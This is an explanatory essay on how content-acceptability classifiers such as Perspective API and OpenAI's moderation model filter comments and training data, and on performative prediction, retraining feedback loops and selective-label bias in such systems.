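# How acceptability classifiers shape the data that later models learn from

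## What acceptability classifiers predict and where they filter

An acceptability classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content by how likely it is to meet with people's approval or comply with a written policy. Newspapers use these scores to hold back readers' comments. AI companies use them to block chatbot replies and to choose the text on which they train new models. The classifiers also learn from examples, including text that earlier classifiers let through or that language models wrote. A filter can therefore change the examples from which later classifiers learn what is normal.

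In an invented example, a reader comments "only an idiot would vote for this" under a newspaper article about a city budget. The newspaper's classifier gives the comment a toxicity score of 0.74, and because the newspaper holds back only comments that score 0.8 or above, it appears. A ruder version of the same complaint scores 0.86, goes into a moderator's queue and is never published. Some months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the page. A company building a language model runs the copied text through its own classifier and deletes whatever scores too high. If the comment scores 0.74 again, a limit of 0.7 would remove it and a limit of 0.8 would keep it. The ruder version is missing either way, because the crawler never copied it. The company trains its model on the text that remains. People then use the model to draft comments, and some of these are posted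 under other articles, where the newspaper's classifier scores them. The team that maintains this classifier also has the language model label several thousand new comments as acceptable or unacceptable, and trains the classifier's next version on those labels.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, describes the same loop for public text as a whole: models draft, people choose what to publish, automated moderation and corpus curation remove some of the text, and later models train on a record that earlier models and filters have already altered. The theory of this loop comes from work on performative prediction, in which predictions change the data later used to evaluate and retrain the model. No known study follows a real filter through several generations of models, so the evidence covers individual links in the loop. Company documents and research papers establish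 that classifiers operate at each point on the comment's path, but this doesn't show how strongly one point affects the next.

### From score to decision

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1. The filter is the rule that turns this score into a decision to publish, block, keep or delete. The simplest filter is a threshold *t*, where content that scores below *t* passes and the rest does not. Changing *t* makes the filter stricter or more lax without changing the classifier. According to Coral's *Toxic Comments*, the comment software Coral Talk sets *t* at 0.8 by default, and each newsroom can change it.

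A false positive is acceptable content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is unacceptable content that it lets through. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. When unacceptable content is rare, false positives can outnumber correct catches even if the classifier seldom errs. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found self-harm content in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or 400 in a million. If a filter caught all 400 and wrongly blocked only 1% of the rest, it would also block about 10,000 harmless prompts, and about 96% of the blocked prompts would be false positives.

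Acceptability scores are easy to misread. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free web service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends in a piece of text and gets back scores for toxicity, insult, threat and other attributes. According to Jigsaw, as reported in *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), each score is the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute, so a comment at 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one at 0.7. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this interpretation claims too much. Jigsaw normalised the scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, which resembles no real comment section, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight in ten readers would object.

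A text's score can also change over time. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without version numbers that researchers could pin. Hartmann and colleagues report that after one such change, 49% fewer prompts in a well-known test set counted as toxic when the set was rescored.

### Raters, policies and moderators

Whether a blocked comment is a false positive depends on whose judgment counts as correct. For its main toxicity score, Jigsaw used the judgments of paid crowd workers. At least ten of them rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to drive somebody out of the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues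 point out that the instructions for raters were looser, because rudeness alone was enough for a comment to count as toxic.

Raters also disagree with each other in ways that a single label doesn't show. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments, including about whether they were comfortable seeing the comment on any platform. A classifier trained on merged labels predicts a judgment that many of the raters did not give.

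OpenAI's 2022 classifier is trained to apply a written policy. Markov and colleagues drew up a taxonomy with five top-level categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment) and subcategories by severity. To limit the influence of annotators' own taste as much as possible, they held regular calibration sessions and rewrote the instructions until annotators applied them alike. Under this policy, a slur is acceptable inside a quotation that someone is criticising, but "I will kill you" counts as violence. The team concedes that the same line might be unobjectionable in a novel.

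Newer systems drop the annotated examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes moderation in which a language model receives the policy text along with the content and applies the policy directly. OpenAI released open models for this purpose and says they can classify content by any policy a developer supplies (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers can then change what the model predicts by editing the policy text, though Palla and colleagues warn that small changes in wording or layout can also change the verdicts.

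A classifier could also try to predict what a community actually sanctions. Some theorists even define norms by such patterns of approval and disapproval, and Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that a forum's moderators rely partly on explicit rules and partly on common sense and the memory of earlier disputes. Some of Perspective's scores come close to this target. The *New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, dating back to 2007, with its moderators' decisions attached. Jigsaw used them to train a score called LIKELY_TO_REJECT, along with others for incoherent, unsubstantial or inflammatory comments. The moderators had created their tags for daily work, years before anyone thought of training a model on them. But the decisions still came from one newspaper's staff, not its readers.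 Rieder and Skop found other news outlets using LIKELY_TO_REJECT to raise the quality of their own discussions, so one newsroom's habits now apply to people who never commented there.

The budget comment can be judged differently under each target. Most raters would probably call it rude. OpenAI's definition of hateful content does not cover it, because people who favour a budget are not an identity group. A *Times* moderator might reject it for adding nothing, and might reject a polite "I agree" for the same reason. A good part of a classifier's apparent accuracy is agreement with the definition used to label the test data. When Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, using a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, theirs did better at hateful content on the test set labelled by OpenAI's taxonomy (0.80 against 0.69), and Perspective did better at insults on Jigsaw's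 data (0.88 against 0.85).

### What people do and what they approve of

All these targets concern approval. In social psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve or disapprove of. "Approval norm" is a plainer name for the latter. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. In one of the experiments, visitors to a hospital found a handbill on their windscreen in a car park that the researchers had either cleaned or strewn with rubbish. In the clean car park 11% dropped the handbill on the ground, and in the littered one 41% did. Visitors presumably disapproved of littering equally in both, but they saw different evidence of what other people do.

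A filter based on acceptability changes the evidence of how people talk. If 300 of 1,000 comments contain an insult, a filter that stops 80% of those and mistakenly stops 5% of the rest will publish 60 comments with insults and 665 without. The share of comments with insults falls from 30% of what people wrote to about 8% of what anybody can read. The 8% looks like the rate at which people write insults, because nothing on the page shows that 275 comments are missing.

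Language models learn from this kind of evidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). In training, a program goes through a huge amount of text, compares the model's probabilities with the word that comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word slightly more probable. Riis shows that a model trained this way ends up matching the next-word frequencies of the public text as closely as its design permits. Retraining repeats this procedure on newer data, starting either from scratch or from the existing weights. A classifier learns in much the same way, except that it predicts a label.

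A model trained on the 725 published comments would thus insult people in about 8% of the comments it wrote, other things being equal. The filter turned an approval norm into a descriptive norm. *Technohybridism* (2026) describes training, in more philosophical terms, as a statistical registration of language that norms have already shaped, and not as "an acquisition of normativity". On that account, model output changes language only through people, who take up some of the generated phrasings and reject others. Only phrasings that enough people take up alter the language that later writers and models meet.

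However, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that finished models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards what some value system treats as ideal. If that ideal and the filter favour the same things, the model's comments could be politer than the published ones, and politer still than the full set that people wrote.

### Four places for one classifier

Acceptability classifiers are used to screen content before publication, check a model's outputs, select training data, and supply labels or rewards. Markov and colleagues list several of these uses for a classifier like theirs, including checking a language model's inputs and outputs, filtering training datasets, and helping to evaluate the resulting models.

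Perspective was first used to screen comments before publication. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times*, Vox Media and others built it into their comment systems. A site can use it to warn writers before they post, sort the queue for human moderators, or publish low-scoring comments without review. Jigsaw advised against leaving the whole decision to the machine. It also made a browser extension, Tune, that hid comments only for readers who chose to use it. Where the filtering happens affects later data, because a crawler can still copy a comment that Tune hides but not one that a newspaper blocks.

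A classifier that filters a model's outputs checks a chatbot's reply before the user gets it. OpenAI still gives developers a free model for this. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text and images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category. OpenAI chooses the threshold for flagging, and a developer who wants a different one has to use the scores. Filters at this stage limit which machine-written sentences can reach the web.

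Filtering of training data is less visible, since neither the writer nor the readers of a text learn that it was deleted. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card lists the company's Moderation API and other safety classifiers among the tools that keep harmful or sensitive material out of the training data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, from 2026, also mentions safety classifiers for this purpose. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Text that one developer deletes from its training data stays on the web, and another developer with a different threshold may keep it.

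When a classifier supplies labels or rewards, the next model learns to match its output, and no text is removed. Researchers have run Perspective over large collections of text, labeled everything that scored above a cut-off such as 0.7 as toxic, and trained new classifiers on the result. In reward training, a developer has a model write many replies, scores each one with the classifier, and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Researchers have also used Perspective to evaluate language models in 61 papers, and some of those models had learned from Perspective's own labels.

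Classifiers also influence their own next versions. At OpenAI, the latest version scored a random sample of user traffic, and the team picked texts for human labelling: some at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the picked texts broke the policy in some respect, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Where real examples were too rare, the team had the language model GPT-3 write them. Perspective stored the comments that websites sent in, unless the sites opted out, and accepted corrected scores from users, so ordinary use produced material for retraining.

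Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will keep it active only until December 31, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February and offers no direct help with migration. It says it is closing the service because progress in AI has reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind. Some Perspective users are moving to general language models, which forum operators are advised to use in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. A site that follows this advice scores the budget comment with the same kind of system that drafts comments for people, and that system has learned from text that other classifiers had already filtered.

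## How a deployed prediction changes the data it is retrained on

The problem studied in performative prediction first came up in economics. In their review of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics could not make economic forecasting work, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still be correct. Suppose that a pollster can publish any forecast from 0% to 100%, and that the vote depends on the forecast without sudden jumps. Then at least one forecast will come true after publication, because on a graph of votes against forecasts, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

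The machine-learning version of this idea dates from 2020 and comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). The paper covers how a deployed model changes the data and how that data shapes the next model. Its evidence is mathematical, with some simulations. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed later work in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of no study that had recorded how real data changes over a series of deployed models.

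### The distribution map

In ordinary machine learning, a developer draws examples from a fixed distribution and looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where loss measures how badly the model does on one example. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, which assigns to each setting of the model's parameters θ a distribution D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters.

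D(θ) depends on how people react as well as on the filter. The filter from the earlier example, which stops 80% of comments with insults, cut their share from 30% to about 8%. That figure assumes that blocked writers give up. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a different reaction, from research on loans, in which rejected applicants return with details copied from other people. If *p*(*z*) is the original share of some kind of content *z*, *g*(*z*) the chance that the model rejects it, and *C* the overall rejection rate, the new share is

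*p*(*z*) × (1 − *g*(*z*) + *C*).

For the comment site, *C* is 0.275, so comments with insults make up 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 + 0.275), or about 14%. With the same filter, their share can be 8% or 14%, depending on what blocked writers do next.

The notation D(θ) also lets the data depend on the exact parameters, as if commenters could read the classifier's weights. Real commenters see only whether their comment appears. Kehrenberg and colleagues list several variants of the theory in which the data depends only on the model's outputs.

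A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over examples *z* drawn from D(θ).

The performative risk is hard to minimise because the parameters affect both the loss ℓ and the data, and a developer usually cannot know D(θ) before deploying θ. In practice, developers retrain. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised procedure repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), finds the model θ₁ with the lowest average loss on that data, deploys θ₁, and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if this procedure returns the same model, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

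"Performative Prediction" uses the example of a biased coin to show that the stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, can differ from the optimal model, which has the lowest error once deployed. The same can happen in moderation. Suppose 70% of raters would object to a certain kind of comment if they saw no score, but they do see the classifier's score, and each percentage point above 50% leads another 0.2% of them to object. A classifier trained before deployment predicts 70%, but 74% object once it is in use. After retraining, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% object. With further retraining, it settles at the stable prediction of 75%, which matches the share of raters who object. The optimal model predicts 83%, although only about 77% then object. Its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because the higher prediction makes raters more unanimous and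 therefore easier to predict.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data reacts. If the parameters of two models are a distance *r* apart, the distributions they cause are at most ε*r* apart. The paper measures this with the earth mover's distance: if each distribution were a heap of earth, it would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other.
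- The strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. With γ above zero there is one best model and no flat stretch around it.
- The smoothness constant *L* is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the example or the parameters change. Perdomo and colleagues write β for it, a letter that later work uses for the strength of feedback.

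Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/*L*, that is, if the data react weakly enough to the deployed model compared with how strongly any given data set favors one best model.

The proof compares two models a distance *r* apart. Deploying them leads to distributions at most ε*r* apart. By smoothness, switching between these distributions changes the slope of the average loss at any given model by at most *L*ε*r*. At the best model for the first distribution the slope was zero, so on the second distribution it is at most *L*ε*r*. By strong convexity, a slope this small can only occur within *L*ε*r*/γ of the new best model. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ε*L*/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same model from any starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. With a factor of 0.5, less than a thousandth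 of the original distance remains after ten rounds. In the example with the raters the factor is 0.2, which is why the prediction gets from 70% to 74.8% in two rounds.

None of the conditions can be dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a smooth loss that is convex but not strongly convex, in which retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. This limits what the theorem can establish about modern classifiers, because a neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights.

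Thresholds, which filters usually apply, can also keep retraining from settling on a stable model. Imagine a classifier that gives a score θ to one widely copied slogan and learns from readers' complaints. If θ is 1/2 or more, the site blocks the slogan, nobody sees it or complains, and the outcome is recorded as 0. If θ is lower, the slogan appears, everyone complains, and the outcome is 1. Each retrained model fits the last outcome, so the scores alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic, without the slogan, to show that a stable model does not always exist.

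Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Their real-world example is a system in Wisconsin's public schools, where pupils get extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. In a large comment section, the jumps may partly average out, since only a few comments are near the threshold at any time. They would not average out for a copied slogan, because every copy gets the same score.

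Even when the data reacts without jumps, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable if the data is highly sensitive to the deployed model. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer pick at random among past models. Their guarantee holds for any distribution map and depends on regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models over *T* rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If the training method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An equal mixture of all *T* models is stable to within that average, meaning that no single replacement could beat the mixture by more than that amount on the data the mixture causes.

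For strongly convex losses, one method that qualifies is to retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. In the slogan example, the scores then approach 1/2 instead of jumping between the extremes. A developer who keeps old data may therefore prevent some oscillations without intending to. But the guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the newest version on its own.

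### When people adjust slowly

The map D(θ) treats the data as depending only on the currently deployed model. In a comment section, the data also depend on past moderation, because regular commenters may need months to find out what a new filter blocks, and old comments stay in the archives. The *New York Times* comments that Jigsaw used for training went back to 2007, so one training set can contain people's responses to many years of moderation.

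Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the deployed model: *d*ₜ = Tr(*d*ₜ₋₁; θₜ), where Tr is the transition map. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the data responds to the new model in each round and the rest stays as it was. If that share is a fifth, about a third of the original distribution remains after five rounds. The process has settled when the distribution no longer changes under the deployed model and that model is the best one for the distribution.

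The condition for convergence is stricter when new data also depend on previous data. The sensitivity ε then covers changes in both the previous data and the model, and ε(1 + *L*/γ) must be below 1. Since *L* is never smaller than γ, ε must be below one half, whereas the theory without history could allow any value below 1. Brown and colleagues show that the stricter condition is necessary with a small example in which the model predicts a single number and the outcome is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction). With ε at 0.6, the outcome would settle at 2.5 if it depended only on the prediction. With the previous outcome included, the predictions go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keep growing, because each outcome affects the next both directly and through the model trained on it.

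A developer can also wait to retrain until people have adjusted. Brown and colleagues compared this with retraining every round, in a simulation using real credit data on 18,357 people, copied into three groups. One group reacted to the current classifier, the next to the previous one, and the last to the one before that. Retraining every round took less time overall, but waiting took fewer retrainings when people's reactions were weak or moderate. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the model was retrained every round, and 2.09% more when the developer waited, so waiting hardly helped the slow group. Except when people reacted very strongly, accuracy became high long before the model stopped changing, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a loop has settled.

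The reactions in this simulation came from a formula. Brown and colleagues note that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is. They read their theorems as conditional statements about when simple retraining is sensible.

### Raters who defer to the score

All the convergence results for single models so far need the model's influence to be limited. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when it is large, and assumes instead that a part of the outcome does not depend on the model at all. If the deployed model gives content *x* the score *f*(*x*), the average outcome is

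α*f*\*(*x*) + β*f*(*x*).

The function *f*\* is the stable signal, α is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The video's quality affects the watching time, but so does the prediction, because the platform prominently displays videos with high predictions.

For an acceptability classifier, the outcome could be the average label from raters who see the deployed classifier's score while labelling. Then *f*\* is the judgement they would reach on their own, and β is how far they defer to the score. This is only an interpretation of the equation, since nobody has measured α and β for such raters.

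The developer trains the next model by minimising the squared difference between scores and labels, plus a penalty δ times the square of each score. Such a penalty is called regularisation, and developers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise. If the average label for a comment is *m*, the best score under this rule is *m*/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for the average label gives

*f*ₜ₊₁ = (α*f*\* + β*f*ₜ)/(1 + δ).

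A score of α*f*\*/(1 + δ − β) stays the same from round to round, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by β/(1 + δ).

Suppose that α is 0.1, β is 0.9 and there is no penalty. On their own, raters would give the comment about the city budget a 0.40, but the deployed classifier gives it 0.74. The next labels average 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.74, or about 0.71. After five rounds the score is 0.60. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so after 22 rounds about a tenth of it is left and the score is 0.43. The classifier therefore eventually returns to the raters' own judgement, even when they give its prediction 90% of the weight. Those 22 rounds take just under two years with monthly retraining and 22 years with yearly retraining.

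If β is 1.2, labels move by more than the score does. This cannot go on forever on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is easier to think of an open-ended scale on which 0 is neutral and higher scores are worse. (For yes-or-no labels, Hardt shows that the update without a penalty has the same form if one applies it to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no". Growing scores then mean probabilities that approach 0 or 1.) Without a penalty, the distance now grows by a fifth each round and retraining diverges. The mistakes of the initial model grow along with everything else, so the ranking of comments never gets rid of them. Retraining converges only if δ is more than 0.2. The following values come from Hardt's formula, with α at 0.1:

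| Feedback β | Penalty δ | Distance after one round | Where the scores settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 90% | *f*\* |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.17 × *f*\* |
| 1.2 | 0 | 120% | nowhere |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 0.33 × *f*\* |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 35% | 0.05 × *f*\* |

A larger penalty makes retraining settle faster, but on smaller scores. It shrinks every score by the same factor, so the comments stay in the order the raters would independently put them in. This is what Hardt means by saying that retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal. The sizes of the scores depend on α, β and δ, and even without a penalty the scores match *f*\* only if α and β add up to 1. With α at 0.2, β at 0.9 and no penalty, every score settles at twice the raters' independent judgement.

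This is a serious limit for a newspaper that blocks every comment above a fixed threshold, because it needs accurate scores. Sorting the moderators' queue requires only the correct order. Suppose the threshold is 2 and raters on their own would score one comment 3 and another 1.5. With β at 1.2 and δ at 0.5, the scores settle at 1 and 0.5. The worse comment still ranks higher, but both now pass the filter. The developer could correct the scale if β were known, and Hardt shows how to estimate it from three successive models.

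Hardt's other remedy is to rescale the scores after each round to keep their overall size constant. The developer gives up on recovering the scale, but the ranking eventually comes out right for any positive α, however large β is, unless the first model ranks everything in exactly the opposite order to the raters. Hardt measures progress by the angle between the deployed scores and *f*\*, which is 0° when the two are proportional and 90° when they have nothing in common. Each round multiplies the tangent of half this angle by at most β/(α + β). With α at 0.1 and β at 1.2, a model that starts at 90° is within 20° after 22 rounds. With β at 12, it is only guaranteed to be within about 80° after the same number of rounds. Strong enough deference could therefore delay convergence beyond any realistic number of retrainings, even though the theorem guarantees it eventually.

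### What the stable-signal result assumes

The ranking can change if raters defer more on some kinds of content than on others. Hardt also works out this case, in which β depends on the content and each kind of content settles on its own scale. Suppose α is 0.1 throughout, and raters defer little on plain insults (β of 0.5) but a lot on slang they don't know (β of 0.9). An insult that they would independently rate 3 settles at 0.6. A slang comment that they would rate 1 stays at 1, and now ranks as the worse of the two. If raters instead take a true weighted average, so that α rises by as much as β falls, both comments settle at the independent judgement, though the slang takes much longer to get there. The theory leaves open the empirical question of which case is closer to how raters behave.

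The signal must also stay constant. Hardt allows *f*\* to change over time and shows that the first model's influence still fades if the feedback is weak enough. But if the raters' own standards keep changing, there may be no fixed set of scores for retraining to approach.

Finally, Hardt's proof requires every kind of content to keep a probability above zero after deployment. The result still holds if some kinds of comment become a thousand times rarer, because the best score for each kind depends only on the labels that kind receives. If a filter blocks a kind completely, no new labels for it arrive, and the update equation has no data for it. Near-complete removal can also cause trouble in practice, since the exact equation assumes unlimited data. If a filter leaves one slang comment in every 10,000 comments, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none.

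### Stable models and good outcomes

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a developer can check whether a deployed model is stable. The developer collects data under current conditions and trains the best model for that data. If the new model does no better than the deployed one, the deployed model is stable. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data gives no reason to doubt the model. It is much harder to find out whether the model is optimal, because data collected under one model does not generally show how people would have reacted to another.

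The raters who defer nine-tenths of the way show how misleading such data can be. Their own judgement of the budget comment is 0.40 and the classifier's score is 0.74, so the classifier's real error is 0.34. But their labels average about 0.71, so a test against those labels measures an error of only 0.03, about a tenth of the real one. If raters copied the score, with α at 0 and β at 1, every classifier would be stable and appear to have no error in such a test.

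Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly from one example to another, and the data is not very sensitive to the model. The distance between them is at most proportional to ε/γ, where ε measures how sensitive the data is to the model and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. This bound allows a large difference when the data reacts strongly. The optimal model is the one that predicts best, which may not be good for the people whose behaviour it predicts.

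Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering as ways to achieve low performative risk. If φ is the deployed model and θ a proposed replacement, the performative risk of θ is its average loss on the current data from D(φ), plus the change in its loss when the data moves from D(φ) to D(θ). Learning, in the usual sense, reduces the first part, while steering reduces the second by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

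Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, study how far a provider can steer outcomes through its predictions in a very simple case. The provider predicts how often a yes-or-no event will happen, and the prediction influences the frequency. The average squared error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual frequencies plus the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If people tend to follow the prediction, the provider can reduce this uncertainty by exaggerating the prediction, which pushes the actual frequency closer to 0% or 100%.

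Suppose, in the formula for a single deployment, that 70% of readers would object to a kind of comment anyway, and that the actual share is a weighted average of this 70% and the published prediction. If the prediction has a weight of 0.3, the provider minimizes its squared error by predicting 85%, and 74.5% of readers then object. If the weight is 0.4, the best prediction is 100%, and 82% object. Both predictions give the provider a smaller squared error than an honest 70% would (0.18 in the second case, against 0.21), and both make readers more hostile to these comments than they would have been. Naive retraining, which takes the latest data as given, stays at 70% in this example. After many rounds of such positive feedback, it ends with an unbiased prediction and no shift in what people do.

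When people do the opposite of what the model predicts, as drivers do when they avoid a road with a forecast of heavy traffic, naive retraining shifts behaviour more than the optimising provider does. Such shifts are not always harmful. Tsoy and colleagues give the example of an exaggerated forecast of a drug's effect, which could help patients through the placebo effect but make it harder to tell which drug is best. Their exact results cover only one yes-or-no variable and a linear response, so the numbers are illustrations and not estimates for any moderation system.

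Ordinary retraining doesn't aim to steer the data, because each round treats the data as fixed. But some methods that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review deploy slightly different models and move towards those with the lowest loss after deployment. A platform does much the same when it tests several versions of a filter on live traffic and keeps the one whose predictions fit best afterwards. There, the version that predicts 100% in the example above would beat the one that predicts 70%.

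## Why blocked content leaves the classifier without labels

When a newspaper publishes a comment, readers can reply to it, vote on it or report it, and the classifier's developer can use these reactions as labels. A blocked comment gets no reactions. Complaints will expose the kinds of comment that the classifier wrongly lets through, but readers can't show that they wouldn't have minded the kinds it wrongly blocks.

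Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing*, call this censored feedback. The decision-maker learns the true label of a case only after deciding in its favour. Their main example is a bank, which finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. In their model, a bank that always follows its algorithm's advice can end up requiring too high a credit score, because it collects no data on the people it turns away.

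### How an error survives retraining

Suppose a forum receives four kinds of comments, 1,000 of each per month. The classifier gives all comments of one kind the same score, which estimates the share of readers who would object, and the filter blocks comments that score above 0.5. Each published comment gets a label from one reader. The developer then replaces each kind's score with the share of objections among its new labels, and keeps the old score for any kind without new labels.

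| Kind of comment | Readers who would object | Old score | Decision | Objections in new labels | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite disagreement | 5% | 0.05 | publish | 50 of 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Sarcastic insults | 70% | 0.10 | publish | 700 of 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Friendly slang | 10% | 0.80 | block | no labels | 0.80 |
| Threats | 95% | 0.95 | block | no labels | 0.95 |

Retraining corrects the score for sarcastic insults within a month. The score for friendly slang was even further off, but retraining doesn't change it, and the forum keeps blocking 900 harmless slang comments every month. A test on published comments would not reveal this error. In the second month the forum publishes only polite disagreement, for which the classifier predicts a 5% objection rate. The actual rate is also 5%, so the measured error is zero.

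Chance alone can produce the same kind of error. If 40% of readers would object to a rare kind of comment, the forum should publish it. But with only ten labels, there is a one-in-six chance that six or more are objections, and the forum then blocks these comments permanently. A kind that 60% would object to can also look harmless after ten labels, but it stays on the site and collects more labels until the mistake becomes clear. Even a classifier with no initial bias will therefore tend to become too strict.

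The example assumes that the classifier's old scores survive when there is no new data. If a developer instead retrains from scratch on recent published comments, the training data has no examples of slang or threats, so the new classifier has to score them by their resemblance to other comments. It might then let through the threats as well as the slang. A later section describes a simulated norm classifier that similarly forgets behaviour once people suppress it.

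### How a system records blocked comments

The score for slang stays at 0.80 because the developer leaves blocked comments out of the training data. In the earlier example of the widely copied slogan, the site instead recorded the lack of complaints as approval, and the scores swung between 0 and 1. If a site treated each block as proof of a violation, it would record 1,000 violations for friendly slang, and the score would rise to 1.

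Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, tested this last practice, which they describe as common in fraud detection. They used more than 500,000 online applications for accounts at a large bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained a model on the first few months, had it flag applications in later months, and added everything it flagged to the next training set as confirmed fraud. At each of four monthly steps, they set the threshold so that the model appeared to flag 5% of honest applicants. Because they only simulated the blocking, they still had the real labels and could calculate the real rate. Among older applicants, the real false-positive rate rose from 8% to 30%, while a bank would still have believed it was about 5%. Dropping training data from earlier months seemed to narrow the gap between the believed and the real rate, but widened the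 difference between age groups.

This is evidence that one classifier's decisions affect the next one's errors, although it comes from banking. A moderation system that records blocked comments as violations has the same structure, but its error rates could grow faster or slower.

The problem is much smaller if somebody labels blocked items. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that this loop exists only where the decision determines which cases enter the training data, and not where every case enters with its label whatever the decision. Moderation systems are often somewhere in between. The newspaper in the first example sends high-scoring comments to a moderator's queue, and OpenAI's team chose high-scoring texts for human labelling. If moderators on the forum checked just 50 of the 1,000 blocked slang comments,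 they would find about 45 harmless, and the score would drop to about 0.10.

Moderators may apply different standards from readers, though, or defer to the score if they can see it. Appeals cover only the blocks that writers contest. If 20 slang writers appeal and 19 win, the classifier clearly makes mistakes with slang. But the 95% success rate is a poor estimate for the other 980 comments, since writers with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. When a company deletes web pages from its training data, the writers usually don't appeal because they don't know about it.

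### The selective labels problem

The same problem arises with human decisions. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court finds out whether defendants return for their hearing only if a judge releases them. Released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those in jail. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) says that medical researchers have long known a related problem as verification bias, where estimates of a diagnosis's accuracy can be wrong if only some patients get the definitive test. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour writes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the system that people want to improve.

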